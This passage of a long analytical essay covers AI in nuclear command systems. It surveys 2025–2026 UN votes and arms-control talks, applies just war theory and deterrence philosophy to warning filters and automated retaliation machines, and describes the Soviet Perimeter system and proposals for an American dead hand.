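**Shared test standards.** Nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could agree on how to test AI before using it in nuclear systems. Su and colleagues compare this with past cooperation on the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also suggest that each country sort its own systems by risk, as the European Union does for civilian AI, and impose stricter rules on the riskiest. Governments could share such methods without revealing their software. A rival would still have to trust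 that the program in use was the one that passed the test, so shared standards would probably do more to prevent accidents than to detect cheating.

Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak is mostly software, so a rival could not easily check it. But a government would benefit from its own firebreaks even if its rival had none, and it could install them now.

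If an American drone's software failed and the drone attacked a Chinese radar, a direct line between the two governments would let American officials explain before China responded. According to ABC News, a proposal in September 2026 called for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. A government that had ordered an attack could use any such channel to claim falsely that it was a malfunction. The channel would work better if both governments had already used it honestly for smaller incidents.

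**Longer decision times.** Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that asks states to take weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A promise not to aim weapons at targets is as hard to check as a promise about AI, because a crew could reload the targets without outsiders noticing. But inspectors could confirm that warheads were in storage rather than on missiles.

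Longer decision times are the most promising substitute because they reduce the gain from adopting AI alone. If every nuclear weapon took hours to prepare, software that saved five minutes would give a lone adopter very little advantage. If its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 4 to 2.5, it would do better under mutual abstention, which is worth 3, and the game would become a stag hunt. But a government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack will not want to slow them down.

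### The United Nations vote on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No country with nuclear weapons voted for it. North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed countries, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

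The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is fairly mild. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming this and stating that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. It invited them to report voluntarily on how they carry out these policies, without harming their national security. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The Assembly did not ask anyone to remove AI, and resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Mexico, which proposed the text, assured delegations that it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing.

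It is odd that the United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, since they had promised human control themselves. In the preamble, the Assembly quoted the British and French pledge with approval, along with the one Joe Biden made with Xi Jinping. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three, affirms their commitment to a world without nuclear weapons and treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the foundation for reaching it.

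The most likely explanation is that they objected to what the Assembly had added to their pledge. They had promised human control only over "critical" actions, but the Assembly demanded it over the whole command system. The preamble also describes eliminating nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on deterrence. Publishing policies that put human control into practice would also reveal more to other countries about the most secret part of these governments' forces, even if each government could choose how much to disclose.

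Another possible reason, a general dislike of international rules on AI, fits only the United States. At the same session it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution passed by 167 to 5, and Britain and France did not join the United States in opposing it, so this reason can't explain their votes on nuclear command.

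Russia told the committee that the resolution was premature because governments had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It also argued that nuclear AI belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. The complaint about definitions is fair, and Su and colleagues make much the same one. But governments are unlikely to agree on definitions without talks, and Russia was asking others to vote down a resolution that called for them.

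Some friendlier countries had reservations too. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Australia voted in favour but wanted more on the opportunities. Switzerland also voted in favour but thought one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with faults specific to AI. Egypt, by contrast, complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear states, and that they still had not supported it.

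The nuclear states might still agree to mutual restraint despite these votes, since a government can accept a principle and dislike a text written mostly by others. But anyone who supports restraint only if rivals agree to it needs promises from those rivals, and 118 votes from countries without nuclear weapons do not provide any. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also concludes that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve.

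The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026 but seems not to have held a second vote on it by early December. In October 2026 India told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and repeated its pledge of human control. It also said it was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. That goes further than its abstention in 2025, though it still depends on others taking part.

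### Talks in 2026

Most of the other forums where the nuclear powers talk produced little in 2026. The conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where several states repeated their pledges of human control, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

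The United States and China have gone further in their talks, at least in words. Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to use their September summit to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. The proposed alert system came out that month. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, their leaders' November promise to keep people involved in military decisions could raise each side's confidence in the other, but probably not by much while it remains unwritten and vague. The promise also assumes that both countries will use AI.

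ABC News reports that the five oldest nuclear powers have helped fund a new Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security at Geiss's institute. Four of them had voted against the resolution on nuclear command, so they may be more willing to discuss the subject among experts than to accept instructions from the Assembly. The centre planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, but Geiss was vague about what it would do.

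Negotiators in Geneva have come closer to a set of rules, though for autonomous weapons, not nuclear command. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to A News. António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

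A defence agency that would give up anti-personnel swarms only if its rivals do too will have no agreement to sign before late 2028, and any agreement offered then may not be binding. In the meantime, its rivals can build swarms. If the decision to build swarms is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without legal force or inspections would leave every party with the same reason to cheat.

The most recent meeting, the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty's 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*. Melissa Parke, who speaks for the campaign behind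 the treaty, said the conference had still influenced them. But her examples were a British inquiry and a French law about people harmed by nuclear tests, neither of which required those governments to give up any military advantage. For a country that will abstain only if its rivals do, the unwritten promise between Trump and Xi matters more than the parties' declaration, because Trump and Xi command nuclear weapons and the parties have none.

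## When national defence justifies a risk to everyone

A government whose rivals will not agree to restraint must still decide whether its own defence justifies putting AI into a catastrophic weapon. Most people accept that a victim may injure someone who attacks them with a knife. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell bases this right on a principle of fairness: if a wrongdoer forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, that person may harm him. Farrell thinks the same principle justifies some violence to deter attacks.

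The principle does not cover bystanders. A farmer in Peru who would starve after a nuclear war has not forced anyone to choose anything, and neither have most citizens of the attacking country. A government that puts them at risk needs a different justification, usually that the alternative would be far worse, which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of war, argues in *Moral Liability to Crime-Preventing Neurointervention* that a person is not liable to force merely because he is certain to commit a crime later, so restraining him in advance would need a justification such as the lesser evil. People who will never attack anyone have an even stronger claim not to be harmed.

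### Six conditions for using AI in defence

Just war theory offers conditions for deciding when defence justifies a risk like this. Adapted to a single use of AI, they are:

1. The threat is real and grave.
2. The AI is necessary, because no less harmful means would meet the threat.
3. The harm it risks, to foreigners as well as citizens, is not excessive for the good it defends.
4. It has a reasonable prospect of success.
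5. A legitimate authority has approved it.
6. Its use ends when the threat ends.

Whether national defence justifies the risk of using AI depends heavily on what the AI does, as two imagined systems show. A warning filter combines satellite and radar data to give officers an estimate of how likely it is that missiles are on their way, and people decide how to respond. A retaliation machine, once turned on, can launch nuclear weapons by itself if its sensors indicate an attack.

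Any country within range of a hostile nuclear power faces a grave threat, but a rival's progress in military AI is not in itself an attack. Katz, in *Preempting Oneself*, quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick on the difference between a country about to attack and one that is merely growing stronger. Nozick denied that the difference was only one of probability. He imagined a country about to use a new device that has a 20 per cent chance of conquering its neighbour and otherwise does nothing. The neighbour would surely be justified in acting against the device, but not in attacking a rival just because experts saw a 20 per cent chance of an invasion within ten years. Nozick's reason was that the rival would still have to make a further decision to do wrong, whereas the device would work without one.

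A government can therefore meet the first condition for both systems by pointing to Chinese or Russian missiles, but not by pointing to research alone. But Nozick's example also counts against the retaliation machine, which, like the device, needs no further decision to fire. Neighbouring countries would have more reason to regard the machine as a present danger than they have with missiles under a president's control.

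The necessity condition is harder to satisfy. A government could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by adding sensors, training more analysts or taking missiles off high alert, so it has to show that the filter achieves something these measures would not. If it refuses to take its missiles off alert, the filter may be the best improvement left, though the government has made the filter necessary by ruling out the alternative.

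The retaliation machine fails this condition in any country with missile submarines at sea, because their crews could still retaliate. It might be necessary for a small country with a few missiles on land and an enemy only minutes away. Its government would still have to explain why officers in several separate bunkers, authorised to fire if the leadership was dead, could not do the same job.

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, says that an act is proportionate only if the good it aims at outweighs the bad consequences it might cause, allowing for how likely each is. Making a warning filter more cautious about reporting an attack reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. A missed attack would be terrible, but a country with submarines could still respond, whereas a false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted. Proportionality therefore favours a cautious filter for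 such a country, which could make foreigners safer too.

The retaliation machine is hard to justify as proportionate. Its only benefit is that it might deter an attack. Once an attack has happened, the people it was built to protect may already be dead, and if it fires after a false alarm, it starts a war. The harm it risks includes the deaths of people in countries with no part in the conflict.

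Refusing AI can be disproportionate too. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention", but accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of moral safety. This is a fair criticism of anyone who refuses a filter that has demonstrably reduced false alarms. But the commander in the paper's example rejects an AI option that is "less proven" than the human process, and in nuclear warning a lack of proof could matter more than a gain in precision.

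An agency could assess a filter's prospect of success by testing it on recordings of thousands of rocket launches, but those tests would not show how it handles an enemy trying to fool the software. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, warns that AI in early warning is vulnerable, brittle and opaque. A brittle system works well on familiar data but fails suddenly on unfamiliar data, and an opaque one gives its operators little help in noticing the failure. The filter could therefore meet the standard for prospect of success only in conditions similar to those in its tests. The retaliation machine succeeds only if it never has to fire. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that automation could make a nuclear threat more credible because a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences, but evidence is needed to show whether such threats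 work.

Legitimate authority normally means that a recognised government, not a general or a militia, decides to use force. The president still makes that decision when using the filter, but deploying the machine means approving in advance an attack whose circumstances the president cannot foresee. The machine might act years later, under a successor who would have refused to attack. A legislature could approve the arrangement by law, but voters can hardly authorise a system whose rules are secret.

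The last condition is awkward to apply to weapons that governments keep for decades. An agency could approve a filter for five years and require new evidence before renewing it, and officers could ignore it as soon as a war was over. But a retaliation machine might keep attacking after the enemy had stopped, because it is meant for a situation in which nobody is left to signal a ceasefire to it. To meet the condition, its designers would have to build it to detect the end of a nuclear war, with no past example to work from.

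A warning filter can therefore meet all six conditions, provided it reduces mistaken alarms. The retaliation machine almost certainly cannot meet them in a country with submarines, and probably cannot in a country without them.

### Supreme emergency

Some people say that a country facing destruction may break ordinary rules of this kind. The best-known version comes from Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, who called such a situation a supreme emergency in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *Even Dirtier Hands in War* gives his three conditions. The state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose the war, and defeat must be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of fundamental rights. The state may then ignore the usual rules, including the one against deliberately killing civilians. Walzer's main example is Britain early in the Second World War, when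 bombers were almost its only way to strike Nazi Germany. He thought bombing German cities might have been justified then, but not later, when Germany was losing.

The emergency he had in mind is imminent, so it is a poor argument for AI in nuclear weapons. Engineers need years to build and test such a system, so a government would have to start before it was in an emergency. If it waited until the week before an expected defeat and installed untested software in its nuclear forces, it would add a new source of error at the worst possible time.

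Walzer's account of nuclear deterrence partly avoids this problem. He thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, since an enemy could destroy a country at any time. Hendrickson writes in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly approved of deterrence, although it rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. Walzer wrote that we threaten evil "in order not to do it", and that doing it would be so terrible that the threat seems defensible by comparison.

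Many philosophers dislike the idea of a supreme emergency. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, reports the objection that Walzer contradicts himself, since he also rejects terrorism by non-state groups, utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences), and the view that morality has no place in war. If a desperate state may kill civilians, it is hard to see why a desperate rebel movement may not. Lund defends Walzer as consistent, arguing that the exception is narrow and rests on the special value of political communities and on doubts about whether abstract philosophy can settle such questions in advance.

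Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, considers in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether the exception would also be open to our enemies. This matters a great deal for deterrence, because leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang can all believe that an attack would destroy their countries, and some may think that losing power would be a catastrophe for the nation. If each government judges its own emergency, all nine nuclear states could claim one permanently, and the exception would hardly limit anyone. Waldron also asks what has to be at stake. The murder of an entire people is different from the fall of a government, though officials can describe both as threats to the nation's survival.

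McMahan attacks Walzer's defence of nuclear deterrence. He interprets Walzer as claiming that deterrence is the surest way for a country to avoid using nuclear weapons itself, and calls this absurd, because a country that scrapped its weapons could not use them. A defender could make the better argument that deterrence stops both sides from using them, but this relies on predicting what would happen with and without deterrence. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines the main justifications for acquiring nuclear weapons, including self-defence and supreme emergency, and finds most of them badly flawed. He would replace them with a stringent standard based on just war principles.

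Another problem is that Walzer's exception weighs the survival of a political community against the lives of enemy civilians. A mistaken nuclear war could also kill people in neutral countries and destroy the community it was supposed to save. Someone could therefore accept the exception for the bombing of Germany and still reject it for a machine that could start such a war.

### The World Court on the survival of a state

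The International Court of Justice considered a similar question after the UN General Assembly asked it in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, recorded in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found by 11 votes to 3 that there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It found unanimously that any use must comply with the rules on self-defence and with the law of armed conflict. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack, and states may never use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets.

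The judges then split 7–7 on the passage that called the use of nuclear weapons generally illegal but left open whether a state could legally use them if its survival was at stake. The passage was adopted on the president's casting vote. Some judges voted against it because they thought it too permissive, and others because they thought it evasive.

The judges also disagreed about what they had left open. Judge Guillaume thought that states remained free to act as they saw fit where the law gave no guidance, so the Court had in effect accepted deterrence. President Bedjaoui, whose casting vote had carried the text, insisted that nobody should read it that way, and thought it rash to rank a state's survival above that of humanity. Judge Fleischhauer would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort, though with an "extremely narrow" margin. Vice-President Schwebel complained that the Court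 had declared that it had no opinion on the supreme issue of the age. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* pointed out that if these weapons were lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would allow them only when a state's survival was at stake, so the Court had refused to decide the case that mattered most.

The opinion predates the current debate about AI, but its finding on threats applies to automated retaliation. The Court held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be, and no state argued otherwise. A government that switched on a retaliation machine would be declaring its readiness to fire whenever certain signals arrived. To stay within the narrow case that the Court left open, the machine would have to distinguish an attack that threatened the state's survival from a smaller one. If the state had already been destroyed, retaliation could not ensure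 its survival.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Some philosophers reject the moral version of the judges' rule about threats. In *Contrived Defenses*, Finkelstein and Katz give an example from criminal law in which a shopkeeper normally may not kill a thief merely to protect property, but it may be permissible to threaten to do so if the threat keeps thieves away. Nuclear deterrence raises the same puzzle on a much larger scale.

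Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, stated the puzzle most precisely by defining a special deterrent situation, in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, the defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people, since the enemy would see through a bluff. Second, this intention would very probably work. Third, the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. Fourth, if the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because that would kill millions of innocent people for nothing.

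Kavka thought that in such a situation it can be right to intend what one knows would be wrong to do, though most people assume otherwise. Normally an intention matters because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds the act never happens. He argued that when an enormous amount is at stake, a person should choose the option with the best expected results, as long as it prevents serious injustice and carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. By this standard the defender ought to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

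A rational and good person cannot form the intention, because they know there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it. To protect the country, such a person would have to become worse, for example by learning to value revenge above the lives of innocent people. Kavka concluded that it can be right for good people to corrupt themselves deliberately.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, accepted the reasoning in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. In such a case, he thought, the crews in the missile fields would be patriots for having formed the intention and "fiends in human shape" for having it. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it. Pruss (2025) discusses on his blog whether a person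 may instil a willingness to do wrong, and concedes that his argument assumed moral certainty that deterrence would work, which real cases typically lack.

Handing retaliation over to a machine seems to solve the puzzle. Kavka mentioned that a defender who doubts his own resolve can pass control to a "retaliation-agent", either a vengeful person or a machine programmed to retaliate. Lewis also listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming the intention to retaliate. The threat would be real even if the president and the officers remained kind and decent.

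This probably does not remove the wrongful intention. Someone who builds a machine to destroy cities after an attack intends those cities to be destroyed if the attack comes, just as someone who sets a trap intends it to close. The machine removes only the later decision whether to retaliate. This makes the threat more reliable because a person making that decision could still do the right thing and hold back, and on Kavka's own assumptions would have conclusive reasons to do so.

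MacIntosh defends letting machines make such decisions. He argues that law and morality consist largely of disciplining ourselves to follow rules, which engineers could program into robots. That might be a good argument for a rule such as never firing on a hospital, but a good person would want to break the rule "retaliate if attacked" once an attack had happened.

Another argument shifts the blame to the attacker. Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, points out that in ordinary self-defence the defender acts last and so causes the attacker's injury, whereas a burglar who triggers a device already in place acts last himself. A government could similarly argue that an enemy who attacked a country protected by a retaliation machine had brought the destruction on itself. This might work if the machine harmed only the leaders who ordered the attack. But it does not cover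 their subjects, who did not trigger the machine, or false alarms, in which there is no attacker to blame.

McMahan thinks the debate about intentions misses what is wrong with nuclear deterrence. He imagines two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, that face the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have moral scruples and have deliberately not decided whether they would. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack, so Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to use its weapons. If the wrong lay in the intention, Sinceria would be guilty and Incertia innocent, which he finds absurd. He also imagines a head of state who has sole control of the weapons and is certain never to fire them. This leader's officers sincerely intend to obey, but there is no risk of use, and McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to bluff if that saved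 millions of people.

McMahan locates the wrong in running a risk that someone will deliberately use nuclear weapons wrongly, and in supporting a policy that runs this risk in one's name. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how a machine affects the risk. Suppose that over ten years Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance of retaliating if it is, a total risk of 0.9 per cent. Incertia has a 4 per cent chance of being attacked and would retaliate half the time, a total of 2 per cent. A third country has a retaliation machine and a 0.5 per cent chance of being attacked, but the machine would certainly retaliate. If the machine also has a 1 per cent chance of firing at a false alarm, the total is about 1.5 per cent, and most of that is the risk of firing at an enemy that has not attacked. Sinceria's officers could decide not to believe the same false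 alarm.

McMahan rejects the argument that the machine still has a moral advantage because nobody has to be corrupted into readiness for mass murder. He calls it bizarre to treat the people who run deterrence as its victims, when the people to worry about are those who would die if it failed.

### How much added risk could be worth it

McMahan accepts that whether deterrence is wrong, all things considered, depends partly on how great the risk is. The same must be true of adding AI, and a simple calculation gives some idea of how small the added risk would have to be. Suppose AI lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. On average this prevents 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. But the AI also adds a chance *b* each year of a mistaken war that would kill 2 billion people, which adds 2,000,000,000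 × *b* expected deaths. The total falls only if

*b* < 10,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000 a year.

A government might reply that it owes more to its own citizens. Suppose all 10 million victims of the attack would be its citizens, as would 200 million of the 2 billion people who would die in the mistaken war.

| How much a compatriot's life counts | Weighted deaths prevented each year | Weighted deaths in a mistaken war | Highest acceptable *b* |
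|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a foreigner's | 10,000 | 2 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ten times as much | 100,000 | 3.8 billion | 1 in 38,000 |
| Only compatriots count | 10,000 | 200 million | 1 in 20,000 |

A government that cared nothing for foreigners could accept only ten times the risk that an impartial one could, because a mistaken war would kill so many of its own people. Partiality would matter more for a country that a nuclear war was likely to spare, but a country with nuclear weapons is unlikely to be spared.

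No agency could confirm from experience that a system was this safe. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, it would need about 600,000 years without a mistaken war to be 95 per cent confident that the system met the strictest figure, and about 60,000 years for the loosest. It would have to rely on engineering arguments and simulations instead, and the people who want the system would probably produce most of them.

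National defence does not conflict with everyone else's safety if the AI makes mistakes less likely. Suppose a warning filter lowers the chance of a mistaken war from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year. If such a war would kill 2 billion people, the filter prevents 100,000 expected deaths a year, even without counting any attacks it deters. Citizens and foreigners both gain, so nobody has to decide how much more a compatriot's life is worth. The dispute about such a filter is over whether it does lower the risk. The same reasoning is hard to apply to a retaliation machine, since it can launch on a false alarm that a person might have rejected.

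The most practical objection to deciding the matter by expected deaths is that nobody knows *b*. An expert might only be able to say that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the calculation could then support either answer. I think the burden of proof should therefore fall on the agency that wants to add the risk. The agency should still use the numbers, because an official who approves the system without estimating *b* is still assuming that it is low enough.

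Another objection is that the calculation leaves out who does the killing. If an enemy destroys a city, the enemy is responsible, but if a government's own software starts a war, that government has killed people who had done nothing to it. Many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a killing, and would want *b* to be well below the break-even figure. Kavka describes a stricter view, Extreme Kantianism, which holds that deliberately imposing serious risks on innocent people is always wrong. He thinks this is unreasonable, since it would seem to forbid driving a dying patient to hospital at dangerous speed. It would also forbid keeping nuclear weapons, with or without AI, so it offers little guidance about software to a government that intends to keep them.

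The calculation also treats 2 billion deaths as exactly 200 times as bad as 10 million. But a war that killed 2 billion people might end civilisation, which would also be a loss to everyone who would have lived later. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing, 2023) discusses the political scientist Joseph Nye's principle that people born later should have about as good a chance of surviving, and of enjoying other important goods, as people alive now. Nye used it to argue for a "just deterrence". The principle would make the acceptable *b* even smaller, but how much smaller depends on how one values people who do not yet exist.

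### Just preparation for war

Whether a weapon is justified depends heavily on a risk that nobody can observe directly, so how a government develops the weapon matters long before it is used. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply just war thinking to this earlier stage. They believe that a state may invest in AI weapons to protect its people, but that it then has a duty to test them rigorously before deploying them and to develop them in ways that do not frighten other states into deploying untested ones.

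They would test a weapon throughout its life, with new tests when it moves to a new environment or changes enough to count as a new weapon. They would introduce the weapon gradually, much as hospitals give junior doctors more freedom as they gain experience. They want testers to compare AI with the alternatives, including a human, and to make sure that the system causes no harm if it fails. When the risks are especially high, they prefer data from real conditions to simulations.

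A warning filter could satisfy much of this. An agency could run it for years beside the existing system, without showing its results to the officers on duty, and compare the two after every missile test and false alarm. If the filter failed, officers could go back to the old displays. It is hard to see how an agency could introduce a retaliation machine gradually, or how one could fail gracefully. Because its risks are so high, it should be tested on real data, but only a nuclear war would provide that data.

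Regan and Davidovic's second duty exists because other states react. States cannot see what software a rival's weapons run, and one that expects AI to give a decisive advantage may rush its own into service. Suppose the country in the calculation meets the strictest threshold, but its success leads a rival to install a hastily built copy that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of the same mistaken war. That adds 20,000 expected deaths a year, twice as many as the first country's AI prevents. A government that counts only its own system's errors could therefore make its citizens less safe.

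To avoid this, Regan and Davidovic advise states not to boast of an overwhelming advantage or talk of an AI arms race. They also want states to publish their testing procedures without the technical details, agree on definitions and share ways of shutting a system down safely. Sharing could help a rival build more effective weapons, and each state has to weigh that risk against the danger of a rival having unreliable ones.

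A government could announce a warning filter and even share its test methods, since a rival also benefits if the filter prevents a mistaken launch. To deter anyone, the owner of a retaliation machine has to make the enemy know about it and fear it, which Regan and Davidovic advise against. They also suggest that states might pledge to keep AI out of their nuclear weapon systems. If the pledge covered early warning, it would rule out both the filter and the machine. Governments that expected the filter to prevent mistaken launches would have good reason to want a narrower pledge.

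## Whether AI makes deterrence stronger or weaker

The main military argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy would believe the threat, whereas it might doubt that a human leader would retaliate. If Russia had just destroyed several American cities, firing back would not save anyone in them and would invite Russia to destroy the rest. A president who thought only about consequences might hold back, and a Russian leader who foresaw this might attack in the first place. The credibility problem is that deterrence relies on a threat that may be irrational to carry out once deterrence has failed.

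A threat to retaliate against an all-out attack is fairly easy to believe, since few leaders would bet their country on the victim not striking back. A threat of nuclear war over an invaded ally or a disputed province is much harder to believe. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a long dispute about such threats. Sceptics such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, while others think leaders can make bolder threats believable by taking risks. Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons keep the peace. Some studies found that nuclear-armed states go to war less often, but Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller questioned such results using different methods.

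### Throwing away the steering wheel

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round the credibility problem. A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that might lead to one anyway. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It can work because a small risk of an enormous loss may outweigh a gain. Suppose a country would gain 5 points by crossing a rival's red line and lose 500 if the rival then used nuclear weapons. It should not cross if it thinks the chance of nuclear use is above 5/500, or 1 per cent.

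Strategists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Herman Kahn, another American strategist, pointed out that the trick fails if the other driver isn't looking or has thrown out his own wheel.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. He thought it would be a frightening and persuasive deterrent, but he rejected it because, if it failed, it would kill too many people too automatically, with nobody able to intervene.

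Methods less extreme than automation, such as putting missiles on high alert, making threats in public or letting junior officers fire, still require a person to decide to launch. An automated system can launch without that decision, so Schwartz and Horowitz expect threats backed by one to be more credible.

This much does not require AI, since a simple circuit could respond to an explosion. AI would let a machine respond to a wider range of events, perhaps including strike aircraft taking off or an army massing at a border. But a machine with a more complicated trigger has more ways to mistake something harmless for it, and those mistakes are harder to foresee with machine learning than with fixed rules.

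### What the Soviet Union built

The nearest thing to a doomsday machine that anyone is known to have built is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985. Combined with Schwartz and Horowitz's description, his account gives this sequence:

1. The Soviet leaders activate the system, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using radiation, light, tremors and air pressure.
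3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it cannot, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Command missiles fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which can take off even if their own crews are dead.

Accounts of the fourth step differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a man with a launch button in a hidden bunker, and considers the system less automatic than the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Two American advocates of a similar system do not mention him and write that losing contact with the leadership triggers the launch of the command missiles.

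The evidence for human officers seems better. Valery Yarynich, who spent his career on Soviet nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). But nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers had. With the leadership silent and the country apparently under attack, they would have had little information beyond the system's output.

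WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran say that Perimeter was also meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If those leaders were sure they could retaliate, they did not have to launch on a doubtful warning. The second veteran said it would "cool down all these hotheads". If this is true, automating the final steps of retaliation gave leaders more time to assess a warning. This is the best argument for such a system, though it comes from men who helped build Soviet nuclear forces.

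Yarynich also called it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret. A system that American leaders didn't know about could not deter them, although it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. They feared that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes, and that stealthy cruise missiles might wreck the command network before anyone detected them.

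They considered three responses without AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as by moving missiles from silos onto trucks and trains. It could attack first whenever intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, in the hope that shared danger would lead them to negotiate. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order one. They did not insist on this option, and said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

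The proposed American system would in one way be more dangerous than Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of an attack that was still on its way. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and silence from the leadership, which are hard to mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) pointed out this difference. It also recalled that Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, had once attributed the Soviet decision to build Perimeter to the high command being "just that crazy".

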